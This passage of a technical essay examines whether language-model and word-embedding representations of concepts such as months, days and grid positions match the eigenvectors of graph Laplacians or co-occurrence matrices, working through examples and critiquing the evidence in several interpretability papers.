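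On Park and colleagues' 4×4 grid, the pattern predicted by the unnormalized Laplacian has a cosine of 0.998 with the random-walk pattern, 0.985 with the symmetric-normalized pattern and 0.961 with the adjacency pattern. The measured PCs had cosines of 0.950 and 0.954 with the Laplacian's eigenvectors, so they lie about 18 degrees from the unnormalized pattern. The adjacency pattern lies 16 degrees from the unnormalized one, so the PCs could be as close as about 2 degrees to the adjacency pattern. To find out which matrix fits best, we would have to compare the same PCs with all four patterns.

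The ring experiment can't show which normalization to use, because every node in a ring has the same degree d. On such a regular graph, D is d times the identity, so the unnormalized Laplacian is dI − A and both normalized versions are I − A/d. These matrices have the same eigenvectors as A in reverse order, so all four predict the same geometry. The same is true of the circle of months and any grid that wraps around at its edges. A ring would become slightly irregular only if we weighted its edges by counts from an actual text, for example by visit frequency, as Yang and colleagues do.

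### A graph chosen afterwards always fits

Suppose a researcher has measured the PCs of n word vectors and now looks for a graph that explains them. The coordinates along the PCs, scaled to length one, give patterns u₁, u₂, …, u_m over the words. These patterns are at right angles to each other, and each sums to zero because PCA centres the vectors. Choose any negative numbers λ₁ < λ₂ < … < λ_m < 0 and define

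L = Σ λₖuₖuₖᵀ + c(I − J/n)

where J is the n-by-n matrix of ones and c is a large positive number. Multiplying by I − J/n subtracts the average from a pattern. For large enough c, L is the Laplacian of a graph with nonnegative weights, and its leading eigenvectors are exactly the measured patterns.

To prove this, we first check that L has the form D − A. L is symmetric, and its rows sum to zero because each uₖ sums to zero and subtracting the average from a constant pattern leaves zero. The entry for two different words i and j is Σ λₖuₖ(i)uₖ(j) − c/n. The sum doesn't depend on c, so a large enough c makes every such entry negative or zero. We set the edge weight between i and j to minus this entry, which makes all the weights nonnegative. Since the rows sum to zero, each diagonal entry equals the total weight at its node.

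The measured patterns uₖ are orthogonal and already centred, so Luₖ = (λₖ + c)uₖ. Every centred pattern orthogonal to all of them has eigenvalue c. Since the λₖ are negative, the measured patterns have the smallest nonzero eigenvalues, in the order of the PCs. These eigenvalues are all different, so repeated eigenvalues can't explain a mismatch.

For example, suppose PC 1 of four word vectors separates one word from the other three, so that u₁ is proportional to (3, −1, −1, −1). With λ₁ = −1 and c = 4, the construction links the odd word to each of the other three with weight 0.75, and links those three to each other with weight 1.08. Applying the Laplacian to this pattern gives 3 × 0.75 × (3 + 1) = 9 at the odd word, which is 3 times the pattern's value there. The pattern therefore has eigenvalue 3, and the two remaining centred patterns have eigenvalue 4.

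If we set each λₖ to minus the variance along its PC, up to scale, and use all the PCs, the edge weight between two words becomes the inner product of their centred vectors plus a constant. The graph's edge weights then come directly from the representation's Gram matrix, so comparing the graph's eigenvectors with the representation is circular. The same problem can arise with any concept graph built from similarities between a model's vectors.

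The spectral account therefore makes a real prediction only if something other than the vectors determines the graph. In in-context graph tracing, the experimenters choose the graph before the model sees any text. For ordinary concepts the choice is less constrained. A ring is the obvious graph for the months, but a graph of the American states could link those that share a border, or link all of them with weights that fall with distance. Karkada and colleagues used distance for the 48 contiguous states, with a predicted association of 10·exp(−d/20) between two states, where d is the distance between their centres in degrees. They chose both constants by eye and found the patterns qualitatively insensitive to them. The distances came from a map, which leaves much less room for fitting than the construction above.

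### The matrix that word embeddings factorize

Instead of choosing a graph, we can ask which matrix training itself decomposes. The answer is clearest for word embeddings, older and simpler models such as word2vec that give each word one fixed vector and learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let P_ij be the probability of drawing words i and j as such a pair, and P_i the overall probability of word i. Then the co-occurrence matrix M* has the entries

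M*_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / (½(P_ij + P_iP_j))

An entry of M* is 0 if two words co-occur as often as expected by chance, positive if they co-occur more often, and negative if less. A pair that co-occurs twice as often as chance has M* = 0.67, close to its pointwise mutual information, log(P_ij/P_iP_j) = 0.69. The two measures diverge for extreme pairs. Words that never co-occur have M* = −2, while their pointwise mutual information is minus infinity. M* is easier to approximate because its entries are bounded.

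According to an earlier result that Karkada and colleagues build on, word2vec approximately solves a matrix factorization problem. It looks for vectors whose inner products reproduce M* as closely as possible. With d dimensions, the best solution keeps the d strongest eigenvectors of M* and gives word i the coordinate

W_iμ = Φ_iμ · √|Λ_μ|

along dimension μ, where Φ_iμ is the word's entry in eigenvector μ and Λ_μ is the eigenvalue. The PCs of the whole vocabulary then follow the top eigenvectors of M* (apart from the effect of centring), and the variance along each is the size of its eigenvalue. This determines how far the points spread in each direction, which Park and colleagues' energy theorem had to take as given.

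M* differs from all four matrices in the table. If we put the P_ij into an adjacency matrix, the degree of word i is P_i, and symmetric normalization divides P_ij by √(P_iP_j). M* instead compares P_ij with P_iP_j, without the square root. Many of its entries are also negative, so they cannot serve as edge weights.

The matrix of inner products of a set of vectors with themselves has only nonnegative eigenvalues, so a model with a single table of word vectors never learns the eigenvectors of M* that have negative eigenvalues. Word2vec has two tables, one for words and one for the words around them, and it can represent a negative eigenvalue by giving the two tables opposite signs along that eigenvector. The geometry of the word table alone then follows |M*|, the matrix with the same eigenvectors as M* and the absolute values of its eigenvalues. This holds only if training starts from a special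 initialization. Otherwise, the two-table problem determines the word vectors only up to an arbitrary linear transformation.

The four-node path shows how much ranking eigenvalues by absolute value can matter. Suppose the text is a long random walk on the path, and we count only words that are directly next to each other. The link at either end occurs three times as often as chance, so its M* is 1. The middle link occurs 1.5 times as often as chance, so its M* is 0.4. Every other pair, including each word with itself, never occurs and has M* = −2. The eigenvalues of this matrix are −4.43, −4.36, 2.03 and −1.24. The only positive eigenvalue has the eigenvector (1, 0.68, −0.68, −1), which preserves the order of the path. If we rank by absolute value, the top eigenvector is instead (1, −1.48, 1.48, −1), which gives every pair of neighbours opposite signs.

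Four words and a one-word window are an extreme case. Karkada and colleagues count pairs up to 16 words apart and give closer pairs more weight. But real text also gives many negative eigenvalues, about as many as positive ones in M* from English Wikipedia. Computing |M*| for the twelve months requires the eigenvectors of the whole vocabulary, so Karkada and colleagues fitted their predictions to M* instead. They say this is why the predictions usually miss the absolute size of the coordinates, though the relative sizes and wavelengths are right.

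Their word embeddings are also a limited test of the training process, because they computed the embeddings by diagonalizing M* and not by running word2vec. The embeddings' agreement with the theory shows that it describes the eigenvectors of the Wikipedia matrix well. Testing whether networks trained in other ways share those eigenvectors requires comparisons with separate models, including the language model Gemma 2 2B, where they found similar shapes.

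### Circles and rippled curves from symmetry

The months form a circle because of a symmetry in the text. Karkada and colleagues assume that the entry of M* for two words on a continuum, such as months or years, depends only on the distance between them. They call this translation symmetry. The kernel C gives the entry for each distance.

The calculation for the six-node ring also works for a ring of twelve months, except that θ is now a multiple of 30 degrees and months at every distance r contribute, not only the two neighbours. The cosine and sine patterns are again eigenvectors with a shared eigenvalue, now ΣC(r)cos(rθ) over all offsets r. The pair with θ = 30 degrees makes one wave per year and places the months on a circle.

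This argument works for any kernel, so every matrix with the symmetry of a ring shares its eigenvectors with the ring's Laplacian. The kernel determines only the order of the eigenvectors. If association falls smoothly with distance, the slowest wave usually has the largest eigenvalue, and the circle appears in the first two PCs. A circle of months is good evidence that association is symmetric and falls smoothly, but it does not show whether the Laplacian had any part in producing the circle.

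The amplitudes are more informative. For an exponential kernel, exp(−distance/σ), summed over repeated trips around the ring, the squared amplitude of a wave with wavenumber k approaches

2σ/(1 + σ²k²)

when the ring has many evenly spaced words. Here positions run from −1 to 1, so the allowed wavenumbers are π, 2π, 3π and so on. If σ is 0.5, which is three months, the wave that repeats twice a year has 32% of the squared amplitude of the yearly wave, and the next has 15%. These overtones bend the circle out of its plane, and in three dimensions the months lie on a saddle-shaped curve.

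A range of historical years has two ends instead of wrapping around, so the slowest pattern of the exponential kernel rises once from one end to the other, and later patterns oscillate more often. Plotting the first two against each other gives an open, horseshoe-like curve, and the higher ones add what interpretability researchers have called ripples. The amplitude formula still holds because the exponential kernel is the inverse of the operation (1 − σ²∂²)/2σ, where ∂² is the second derivative. Applying this operation to the kernel gives a spike at zero distance. The operation multiplies a sine wave by (1 + σ²k²)/2σ, so the kernel multiplies it by 2σ/(1 + σ²k²). The term −∂² is the continuous version of the path Laplacian.

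### How close the exponential kernel comes to a path Laplacian

We can make this link exact on a finite path. For evenly spaced words, the exponential kernel gives the entry ρ^|i−j| for words i and j, where ρ is between 0 and 1. In signal processing, the same matrix describes a signal in which each value is ρ times the previous one plus noise. According to *Exact fast factorizations of the AR(1) Karhunen-Loeve transform* (2026), its inverse, multiplied by 1 − ρ², has only three nonzero diagonals. The main diagonal is 1, 1 + ρ², …, 1 + ρ², 1, and the entries next to it are −ρ. *Direct Factorization of the Karhunen-Loève Transform of AR(1) Sources* (2026) notes that the kernel and this inverse have the same eigenvectors in reverse order, so the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue in one has the smallest in the other.

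We can rewrite the rescaled inverse as

ρL + (1 − ρ)²I + ρ(1 − ρ)E

where L is the unnormalized path Laplacian and E has a 1 on the diagonal at each end node and zeros everywhere else. The middle term does not affect the eigenvectors. If E were absent, the exponential kernel would have exactly the eigenvectors of the path Laplacian, with the smoothest first. The difference between them is a single extra entry at each end.

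Those two entries are enough to change the prediction. On the four-node path, the second entry a of the slow pattern solves a² + (1 + ρ)a − 1 = 0. As ρ approaches 1, a approaches the unnormalized Laplacian's 0.41, and as ρ approaches 0, it approaches the adjacency matrix's 0.62. At ρ = 0.5, a equals 0.5, the value for the random-walk Laplacian. One family of kernels can thus reproduce three of the four patterns in the table, depending on how fast association falls with distance, but not the symmetric-normalized Laplacian's 0.71.

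On a long path, the outcome depends on how σ compares with the length of the whole range. The slowest pattern has a wavenumber of π/2, or 1.57, for the path Laplacian and between π/2 and π for the exponential kernel. When σ = 1, half the range, the kernel's wavenumber is 2.03. Predicting the geometry of years from a path Laplacian therefore gives the right order and general shape but misplaces the ends, unless words at opposite ends of the range are still strongly associated.

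The Wikipedia counts follow the exponential kernel well, with some exceptions. The entries for a month with itself do not fit, but changing them all by the same amount does not change the eigenvectors. For the year data, Karkada and colleagues first had to add a constant to the kernel because M* has negative entries there. They expect centring to remove the constant's effect. The curve for the years has kinks at the two world wars, whose coverage in Wikipedia breaks the symmetry. They left May out when computing the PCs of the months because the word has other meanings.

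They also propose the kernel as an explanation for Park and colleagues' grid. On a 4×4 grid with an exponential kernel, the predicted embedding keeps the centre of the grid intact and distorts its edges, as in the published plots. They suggest that language models count co-occurrences within the prompt and do something like factorizing the counts, but this remains a hypothesis. The Laplacian's embedding of the grid is also wider in the middle, so the distortion alone is not evidence for one matrix over the other.

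### The circle without links between months

If a graph over the months caused the circle, removing all the graph's edges should destroy the circle. Karkada and colleagues tested this on the 25,000 most frequent words of English Wikipedia. In the abstract they describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but in the experiment they edited the co-occurrence statistics. For every pair of months they set P_ij = P_iP_j, the value expected by chance, which makes the twelve-by-twelve month block of M* zero. They left the rest of the matrix unchanged and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings.

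The months still formed a circle in calendar order (again without May in the PCA). The Gram matrix of their vectors also closely matched the original associations between months, which the edited matrix no longer contained.

Deleting the sentences themselves would be a different test. It would push the months' entries towards −2, the value for words that never co-occur, whereas the edit sets them to a neutral 0. It would also remove some of the months' links to other words in those sentences. Editing the matrix is a narrower test of whether the remaining 25,000 words carry enough information to rebuild the circle.

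Two words that co-occur no more often than chance can still get the same embedding because both co-occur with a third word. Suppose a vocabulary contains only "December", "January" and "ski". Each month has an entry of 1 with "ski", and all other entries are 0, including the one between the two months. The eigenvalues are √2, −√2 and 0, and the embedding formula gives December and January the same vector, with an inner product of 0.71.

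Karkada and colleagues argue that the limited number of dimensions is part of the explanation. They say that with as many dimensions as words, inner products between vectors would reproduce the matrix, so the edited months would have inner products of zero. This holds only if the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The edited M* must have some, because its month rows have zeros on the diagonal but nonzero entries elsewhere, which is impossible otherwise. By their own formula, the word vectors then reproduce |M*|, whose month block need not be zero, as the example with "ski" shows. Their result at 1,000 dimensions is sound, but this argument does not show that the circle would vanish at 25,000.

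They then tested which helper words matter. Using only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, with the links between months still set to zero, they again recovered the months in order. With the number words from "one" to "seventeen" as helpers, they did not. In a larger test, they ranked the vocabulary by how strongly each word lined up with a position in the year, and the top 100 words gave a very good reconstruction. The error shrank roughly as one over the square root of the number of helpers. Adding random words also reduced the error, but more slowly. Because the ranking came from the month embeddings, the seasonal words were bound to be good helpers, so the number words and random words are the more useful comparison.

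Their explanation is a hidden variable, the time of year t. Each word has a season in which it is most common, and its probability at time t is P(i)(1 + g(t − t_i)), where t_i is the word's peak and g falls away symmetrically on both sides. They further assume that

- every seasonal word has the same g,
- the peaks are spread evenly over the year,
- two words occur independently of each other once the time of year is fixed.

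Averaging over the year then makes the association between two words depend only on the distance between their peaks. The whole seasonal vocabulary has ring symmetry, and the months are twelve of the many words on the ring.

In this model, the months' positions are robust to the edit when the number N of seasonal words is large. The eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns, and the gaps between them, grow in proportion to N. The edit changes only 144 entries, none by more than 2, so its operator norm is at most 12 × 2 = 24 for any N. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, the squared change in each eigenvector therefore falls at least as fast as 1/N². The months' share of each eigenvector's squared length falls only as 1/N, so even if the entire change fell on the months, they would keep their places for large N.

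Real words do not all have the same seasonal profile, and many have none. Karkada and colleagues therefore extended the model with yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not royal, that affect co-occurrence independently of the season. The seasonal patterns and the attributes then occupy separate eigenvectors, and the circle remains. This result depends largely on the independence assumption, which words whose meaning mixes season with other attributes would violate.

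The experiment rules out a graph over the months alone as the cause of their circle in word embeddings, because the circle survives when that graph has no edges left. A ring graph can still describe the result correctly. If a graph is the cause, it has to include many other words, and the months get their order from that larger graph. The experiment does not show that the same holds inside a language model, since nobody retrained one on text without links between months.

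### Graphs built from prediction

Language models learn by predicting the next token from everything before it, not by matching counts of word pairs. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) derives the matrix that determines the model's word and context vectors under this objective. Each row is a word and each column is a context, meaning the text that precedes a token. An entry is 1 if the word follows that context anywhere in the training data and 0 otherwise. The average of each column is subtracted, and the result is factored by singular value decomposition. The left singular vectors, each scaled by the square root of its singular value, give the word vectors, and the right singular vectors give the context vectors.

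In this matrix, words are close if they can follow the same contexts, whether or not they ever appear near each other. This gives a different geometry on the four-node path. If the context is the current word, the matrix of ones and zeros is the adjacency matrix. Nodes 1 and 3 can both follow node 2, while nodes 1 and 2 never follow the same word. The leading pattern is 1, −1.62, 1.62, −1, which groups node 1 with node 3 and node 2 with node 4. Its singular value is 1.62, while the smooth left-to-right pattern has a singular value of only 0.62, the smallest of the three.

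The matrix also doesn't record how often a word follows a context. Given enough text, every month will follow a context like "the festival takes place in" at least once, so the rows for the twelve months become nearly identical. The circle of months would then have to come from contexts that some months never follow, or from the frequencies that this theory leaves out.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis make strong assumptions to get this result. They assume that training can choose each context's vector freely, without the limits that a real network's architecture imposes. They also study the limit in which the penalty on large weights shrinks to zero. The exact solution in that limit is a related matrix, which they replace with the centred matrix of ones and zeros. They prove that this substitution is valid in symmetric cases and support it with experiments in others. The result also requires at least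 as many dimensions as words, whereas Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions for a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

Zhang (2025), in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, uses a graph whose nodes are contexts and whose edge weights measure how similar two contexts' next-token probabilities are. Zhang lists several measures, including the sums over all tokens w of p(w)q(w) and of √(p(w)q(w)), where p and q are the two distributions. On the four-node path, both give a positive weight to contexts that end in nodes 1 and 3, and to those that end in 2 and 4, and zero to all other pairs. The graph therefore splits into two unconnected pieces, and the first nonconstant pattern of its Laplacian puts 1 and 3 on one point and 2 and 4 on another, which loses the order of the path. The grid that Park and colleagues found has no such split in its first two PCs, so a graph of one-step predictions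 does not describe that experiment. However, Zhang's theory is about training, not about what a trained model does with its prompt.

Zhang presents low Dirichlet energy on such a graph as a general principle of next-token training, but the bound on the energy requires that the model predicts well, that the graph gives large weights mainly to pairs of contexts with similar predictions, and that the final layer never maps very different vectors to almost the same prediction. To predict eigenvectors, Zhang replaces the training loss with a simpler quadratic upper bound and requires the representation to have equal variance in every direction. Without a constraint of that kind, the bound does not single out any set of eigenvectors. With this constraint, the leading directions are those in which the context vectors correlate best with the average output vector of the next token. The similarity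 measure in this result can be negative for some pairs of contexts, so the matrix it defines is not the adjacency matrix of a graph with nonnegative weights.

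## What happens when unrelated features occupy the leading dimensions?

The spectral account predicts the leading PCs, but PCA orders PCs by variance alone. If the words differ in some way unrelated to the graph, and that difference spreads the vectors further apart than the graph's layout does, it will occupy the first PCs even when the graph and matrix are right.

Suppose twelve words lie on a ring of radius 2.83, with a variance of 4 along each of its two axes. Each word also has a yes/no feature, stored on a third axis as +2.24 or −2.24, with a variance of 5. If yes and no alternate around the ring, the feature is uncorrelated with both ring coordinates. PC1 then captures the feature, and the ring moves to PCs 2 and 3. A plot of the first two PCs shows the ring edge-on, as two parallel lines of points. PC1 has a cosine of zero with both predicted eigenvectors, because the alternating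 pattern is the roughest eigenvector of the ring's Laplacian. The feature also raises the Dirichlet energy from 26 to 266, although the ring itself is undistorted.

If the feature's variance is also about 4, the PCs can be any three perpendicular axes, each mixing the ring and the feature.

The feature can also divide the ring in half, with yes for six consecutive words and no for the other six. About 83% of this pattern's squared length lies in the plane of the ring's slowest patterns, so the feature and the ring reinforce each other. PC1, PC2 and PC3 have variances of 8.6, 4 and 0.4, and the points form two arcs that face each other across a wide gap. Yet PC1 has a cosine of 0.97 with one predicted eigenvector, and PC2 matches the other exactly. More than half of PC1's squared length lies along the feature's axis, so a researcher who looked only at the cosines would attribute to the ring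 graph variance that comes largely from the feature.

A single unusual word among the twelve also occupies PC1 if it is displaced along its own axis by more than about 2.6 times the ring's radius. Karkada and colleagues excluded May from their PCA of the months for a similar reason. They also found that when the prompt makes clear that May is a month, the month vectors in a language model form a more circular arrangement from layer to layer.

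### Two rings for the days of the week

Park and colleagues tested this kind of competition directly using the days of the week, which language models already place on a circle in calendar order. They shuffled the seven days into a new ring, which joined days that are not adjacent in the week, and gave Llama-3.1-8B random pairs of neighbours from that ring.

After layer 21, PCs 1 and 2 still showed the calendar circle, and lines drawn between the newly linked days formed a star across it. In PCs 3 and 4, the same lines formed a ring. When Park and colleagues computed the Dirichlet energy of the new graph separately for each pair of PCs, they found the decrease with context in PCs 3 and 4. The model at first favoured the next or previous calendar day. This preference dropped quickly as the context contradicted it, and with more context the predictions came to follow the new ring, even though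 the calendar circle still had the most variance.

By the energy theorem, the first two PCs of a minimum-energy representation are the two smoothest patterns on the graph. Here the first two PCs are patterns from a different graph, the calendar ring. Suppose the new ring links days three apart, in the order Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday. Its Laplacian has the nonzero eigenvalues 0.75, 2.45 and 3.80, each occurring twice. The calendar circle consists of the two patterns with eigenvalue 3.80, which are the roughest possible on the new ring but have the largest singular values. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply to this representation, which is far from the minimum of the new graph's energy.

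A weaker version of the prediction might still hold. If we fix the calendar patterns and minimise the energy over everything perpendicular to them, the next PCs should be the smoothest remaining patterns. For a ring that links days three apart, these patterns form exactly the new ring. For a less regular order, the new ring's patterns overlap with the calendar's and cannot appear intact in PCs 3 and 4, so the weaker version predicts a particular distortion. Park and colleagues did not test this, and they report no cosines for the days.

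A star-shaped ring in PCs 3 and 4 could also be an overtone of the calendar circle, which should have overtones in later PCs, as the circle of months does. The first overtone goes around twice per week and places days three apart next to each other. If the new graph happened to link days three apart, PCs 3 and 4 could show its ring before the model had read any context. The fall in energy in these PCs suggests that the context did contribute, since a fixed overtone would not change. For any given order, plotting the same PCs for the days in unrelated text would show whether the ring was already there.

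The days of the week had strong prior structure, but a ring can also shift to later principal components without it. Park and colleagues found the ring of unrelated words in PCs 2 and 3 for Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model, and it is not clear what occupied PC1.

### What a narrow network keeps

In the worked example, every pattern had its own axis. Real networks have far fewer dimensions than concepts, so some patterns disappear instead of just moving to later PCs. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026), which derives the shapes that symmetric word sets should form, notes that a word embedding with too few dimensions cuts off the patterns with small eigenvalues.

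If a two-dimensional network compressed the first example, it would keep the yes/no feature and one axis of the ring. The ring would collapse to a line, and words directly across that line from each other would land on the same point. Since the ring's two patterns have equal variance, the surviving axis would be arbitrary.

Which patterns appear in the leading dimensions depends on the whole vocabulary. A pattern confined to twelve words can have a much smaller eigenvalue than patterns that run through thousands of words. The months' pattern is more likely to appear there because many other seasonal words share it.

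Truncation mostly removes fine detail. For words spaced evenly along a line, such as years, Karkada and colleagues prove that a linear formula can recover positions from the top r PCs with a squared error that falls at least as fast as 1/r, as long as patterns that vary more slowly have larger eigenvalues. For positions on a map, the guaranteed rate is only 1/√r. In their comparison of the US states, word embeddings with fewer dimensions even reflected geography more faithfully, which they attribute to better resistance to noise.

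Networks can also represent more features than they have dimensions by letting features share directions, which is called superposition. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders, networks that compress their input to m dimensions and then reconstruct it. The input had twelve features whose correlations followed a ring. With fewer than six dimensions, the learned feature vectors formed a circle. With six to ten dimensions, an autoencoder with a ReLU (a function that replaces negative outputs with zero) placed the features in opposite pairs instead. Six axes can hold twelve features this way because activating one feature gives its partner a negative value, which the ReLU removes. With twelve dimensions, each feature had its own axis. A purely linear autoencoder kept the circle at the sizes where the ReLU version switched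 to pairs.

The correlations were the same at every width, so a Laplacian built from them would make the same prediction each time. The effect of width also depends on the training objective. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, an embedding with enough dimensions reproduces the associations between words, including their ring structure. An autoencoder with enough dimensions only has to reconstruct each feature separately, which it does best with perpendicular vectors, so added width removes the circle.

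Prieto and colleagues saw the same effect in text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a Wikipedia corpus, excluding common function words, and recorded which of them appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. At 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle. As they widened the network, the months lost their arrangement while the first ten Roman numerals still lay in order, so different concepts can lose their layouts at different widths. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours shared directions because keeping d features on separate axes requires a total squared weight of about d, while projecting them onto m shared dimensions requires only m.

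### Which features share a subspace?

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes geometrically how unrelated features divide the available space. Its example places five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form an equilateral triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. If all the vectors have length one, the matrix F = WWᵀ, where the columns of W are the feature vectors, has eigenvalue 2 on the coin's axis and 1.5 in the triangle's plane. Because the five vectors average to zero, their PCs follow the order of these eigenvalues. The coin comes first because it has two features in one dimension, while the triangle has three features in two. The layout of the hand game therefore appears in PCs 2 and 3.

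The fraction of a dimension that a feature uses is its length to the fourth power, divided by the sum of its squared inner products with all the features, including itself. This gives 2/3 for each feature of the triangle and 1/2 for each side of the coin, for a total of exactly 3. Ivanov and colleagues prove that if these fractions add up to the number of dimensions, each feature vector lies in a single eigenspace of F. The proof gives each fraction an upper bound, and these bounds add up to the number of dimensions. If the fractions have the same total, each must equal its bound, which is possible only if the feature vector lies in a single eigenspace.

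They trained 3,200 small autoencoders with 1,024 features in 16 to 512 dimensions and varied how often the features were active. The fractions always added up to nearly the full width, falling slightly further short when features were very rare. Features in different eigenspaces do not interfere, so a concept's layout could in principle survive intact even outside the leading PCs.

Two concepts can share an eigenspace without being related. For example, two unrelated coins both give eigenvalue 2, so F has a single two-dimensional eigenspace containing both, and PCA could return any rotation of their axes. The synthetic features in the main runs were all equally important and equally rare, so any groups reflected how the network packed them rather than what they meant. Ivanov and colleagues verified full use of capacity only in these toy models.

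### Concept directions with little variance

If frequent or grammatical differences take up the high-variance directions of a large model, concepts may lie mostly in the lower-variance ones. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested for this in 17 language models. For each of 27 contrasts, such as male and female or a verb and its past tense, they averaged the differences between the final-layer vectors of paired words. They then projected each average onto the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the unembedding vectors, which convert the model's final vector into a score for each token.

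On average, the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues had to account for 92.6% of the total variance before they contained half of a concept's squared length, compared with 75.8% for random directions. The gap was close to zero in the two Llama 3.2 models and reversed in OLMoE, where the figures were 62.0% for concepts and 73.6% for random directions.

Acharya and colleagues also report a score that is negative when a direction lies mostly in the low-variance part. The score is negative for all 17 models, but random directions in the Qwen models already score between −0.16 and −0.21. Linear classifiers trained to detect the concepts were meant to confirm the result by a different method, but in Qwen2.5-3B they scored −0.185, barely different from the −0.175 for random directions.

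Acharya and colleagues fairly warn that methods that look only at the top PCs may miss concepts. But they measured variance in the unembedding matrix, whereas Park and colleagues ran PCA on the average activations of 16 words. A direction with little variance across the whole vocabulary can still be the main difference among those 16. Restricting PCA to the words in the graph therefore partly solves the problem, although the days of the week show that other features of the same words can still occupy the top PCs.

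### Two graphs in one prompt

*Belief or Circuitry?* places the same 16 words on both a ring and a 4×4 grid, then gives Llama-3.1-8B a context made of 100-token segments, each drawn from a walk on one of the two graphs. It reports that at 1,400 tokens of context, with both graphs equally likely, PCA of the mean word vectors at layer 26 recovers both layouts "in orthogonal subspaces simultaneously". It argues that this is evidence against local copying, because a circuit that only accumulates local transitions would produce a single blend of the two layouts.

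Orthogonality is weak evidence here. Any two PCs from one analysis are perpendicular by construction, and subspaces from separate analyses are usually nearly perpendicular in such a large space. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) measured an average angle of 88.7 degrees between random low-dimensional subspaces in a residual stream of about 4,000 dimensions. The figure of the grid and ring layouts draws the grid's edges and then the ring's edges on the same plots, which cannot by itself show that the layouts lie in different planes. The paper with that figure leaves the angles between its subspaces and the Laplacian eigenvectors to future work.

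Its energy measurement does not show a closer match to the graph either. Lower energy means a closer match, but after correction for the number of neighbours, the energy rose slightly, from 0.785 at short context to 0.828 at 1,400 tokens, with an uncertainty of 0.076. A perfect 16-word ring would score 0.08, and vectors unrelated to the ring would score about 1.07 on average. Most of the variance in the word vectors must therefore lie outside the smooth patterns, whatever the first PCs show.

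The claim about blending assumes that adding two sets of transition counts destroys both layouts. We can check this with two rings on the same 16 words, since the sum of their adjacency matrices has wave patterns as eigenvectors. The first ring links consecutive words, and the second links words five places apart in one case and seven in the other. The table gives the eigenvalue of each nonconstant pattern.

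| Waves around the first ring | Second ring links words 5 apart | Second ring links words 7 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 2.61 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −2.61 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −2.83 |
| 7 | −1.08 | 0 |
| 8 | −4 | −4 |

When the second ring links words five places apart on the first, the strongest pair of patterns makes three waves around the first ring, which is the second ring's spectral embedding. The next pair is the first ring's embedding, so the leading four patterns of the blended matrix contain both rings, each undistorted in its own plane. When the links are seven places apart, the strongest pair makes two waves around each ring and puts words eight places apart on the same point, so neither ring appears in the leading plane. Adding local counts can therefore give separate layouts or a blend, depending on how the two graphs line up.

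For a rough estimate, suppose the ring and grid walks each provide half the transitions. Each of the ring's 16 edges then occurs 1.5 times as often as each of the grid's 24, so we can weight the ring's edges 1.5 and the grid's 1. When the ring's order is random relative to the grid, the grid's two slopes have an expected energy of 3.8 on the combined graph, and the ring's slowest patterns have 3.4. The average over all nonconstant patterns is 6.4, so both layouts are unusually smooth on the combined graph. Its leading eigenvectors should contain a good part of each, mixed with other fairly smooth patterns. To know how much, we would have to compute the eigenvectors for the actual placement of the words. Until someone does this, finding both layouts in the PCs does not rule out local counting. The paper's patching and steering experiments are separate evidence.

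The same calculation applies to the days of the week when a new ring linking days three apart is added to the calendar ring. If the calendar links have between about 1.8 and 2.8 times the weight of the new ones, the strongest pair of eigenvectors gives the calendar circle, the second gives the new ring, and both pairs have positive eigenvalues. A single matrix combining associations from training and the prompt would then reproduce the observed order of the PCs.

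### The cost of searching later PCs

Unrelated features can displace a layout from the first two PCs, so it is reasonable to check later ones. But every extra pair of PCs is another chance to find a match by accident. In the days experiment, seven words leave six dimensions after centring, and the calendar circle takes two of them. If the new ring's plane lies entirely in the other four, as it does when the ring links days three apart, a random plane in those four dimensions overlaps it by 0.5 on average, and by at least 0.8 in about 5% of cases. If PCs 3 to 6 had no relation to the new graph, at least one of their six pairs would reach 0.8 about 28% of the time.

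Larger graphs make accidental matches rarer. With 16 words, a given pair of PCs has about a 1% chance of containing more than half of the squared length of one predicted pattern. There are 105 pairs, so a full search should turn up about one such match by chance. A single pair is much less likely to match both of a layout's coordinates this well.

The choice of layer widens the search, since Park and colleagues did not use the same layer for every graph. Neighbouring layers are similar, so 32 layers give more than one chance to find a match but fewer than 32 independent ones. A fair baseline has to include this search. We can shuffle the words as Nava and Wyart do, run the same search over layers and PC pairs, and record the best score for each shuffle. We should then compare a match in PCs 3 and 4 with these best scores, not with the average overlap of a single random plane.

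## Can a network store a graph without using its Laplacian eigenvectors?

Unrelated features can push a graph's layout into later principal components without removing it. But a network can also predict every edge correctly from node vectors that have no layout. In other cases, the vectors have a clear structure, but adjacency doesn't determine it. The three main candidates for encoding a graph without its Laplacian eigenvectors are a lookup table, a layout determined by predictions, and, for hierarchies, a system of perpendicular directions.

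### Edges in a lookup table

Noroozizadeh and colleagues study networks that memorize the edges of a fixed graph during training. Given a node u, the network assigns every node v a score f(u)[v], and u's neighbours should get the highest scores. In associative memory, the score is

f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

where Φ(u) is the vector of node u and W is the sum of the matrices Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ over all edges. The node vectors are arbitrary, as long as they are perpendicular or nearly so. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions almost always are. Geometric memory has no such matrix. In its simplest form, the score is

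f(u)[v] = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

so the positions of the vectors have to carry the information about which nodes share an edge.

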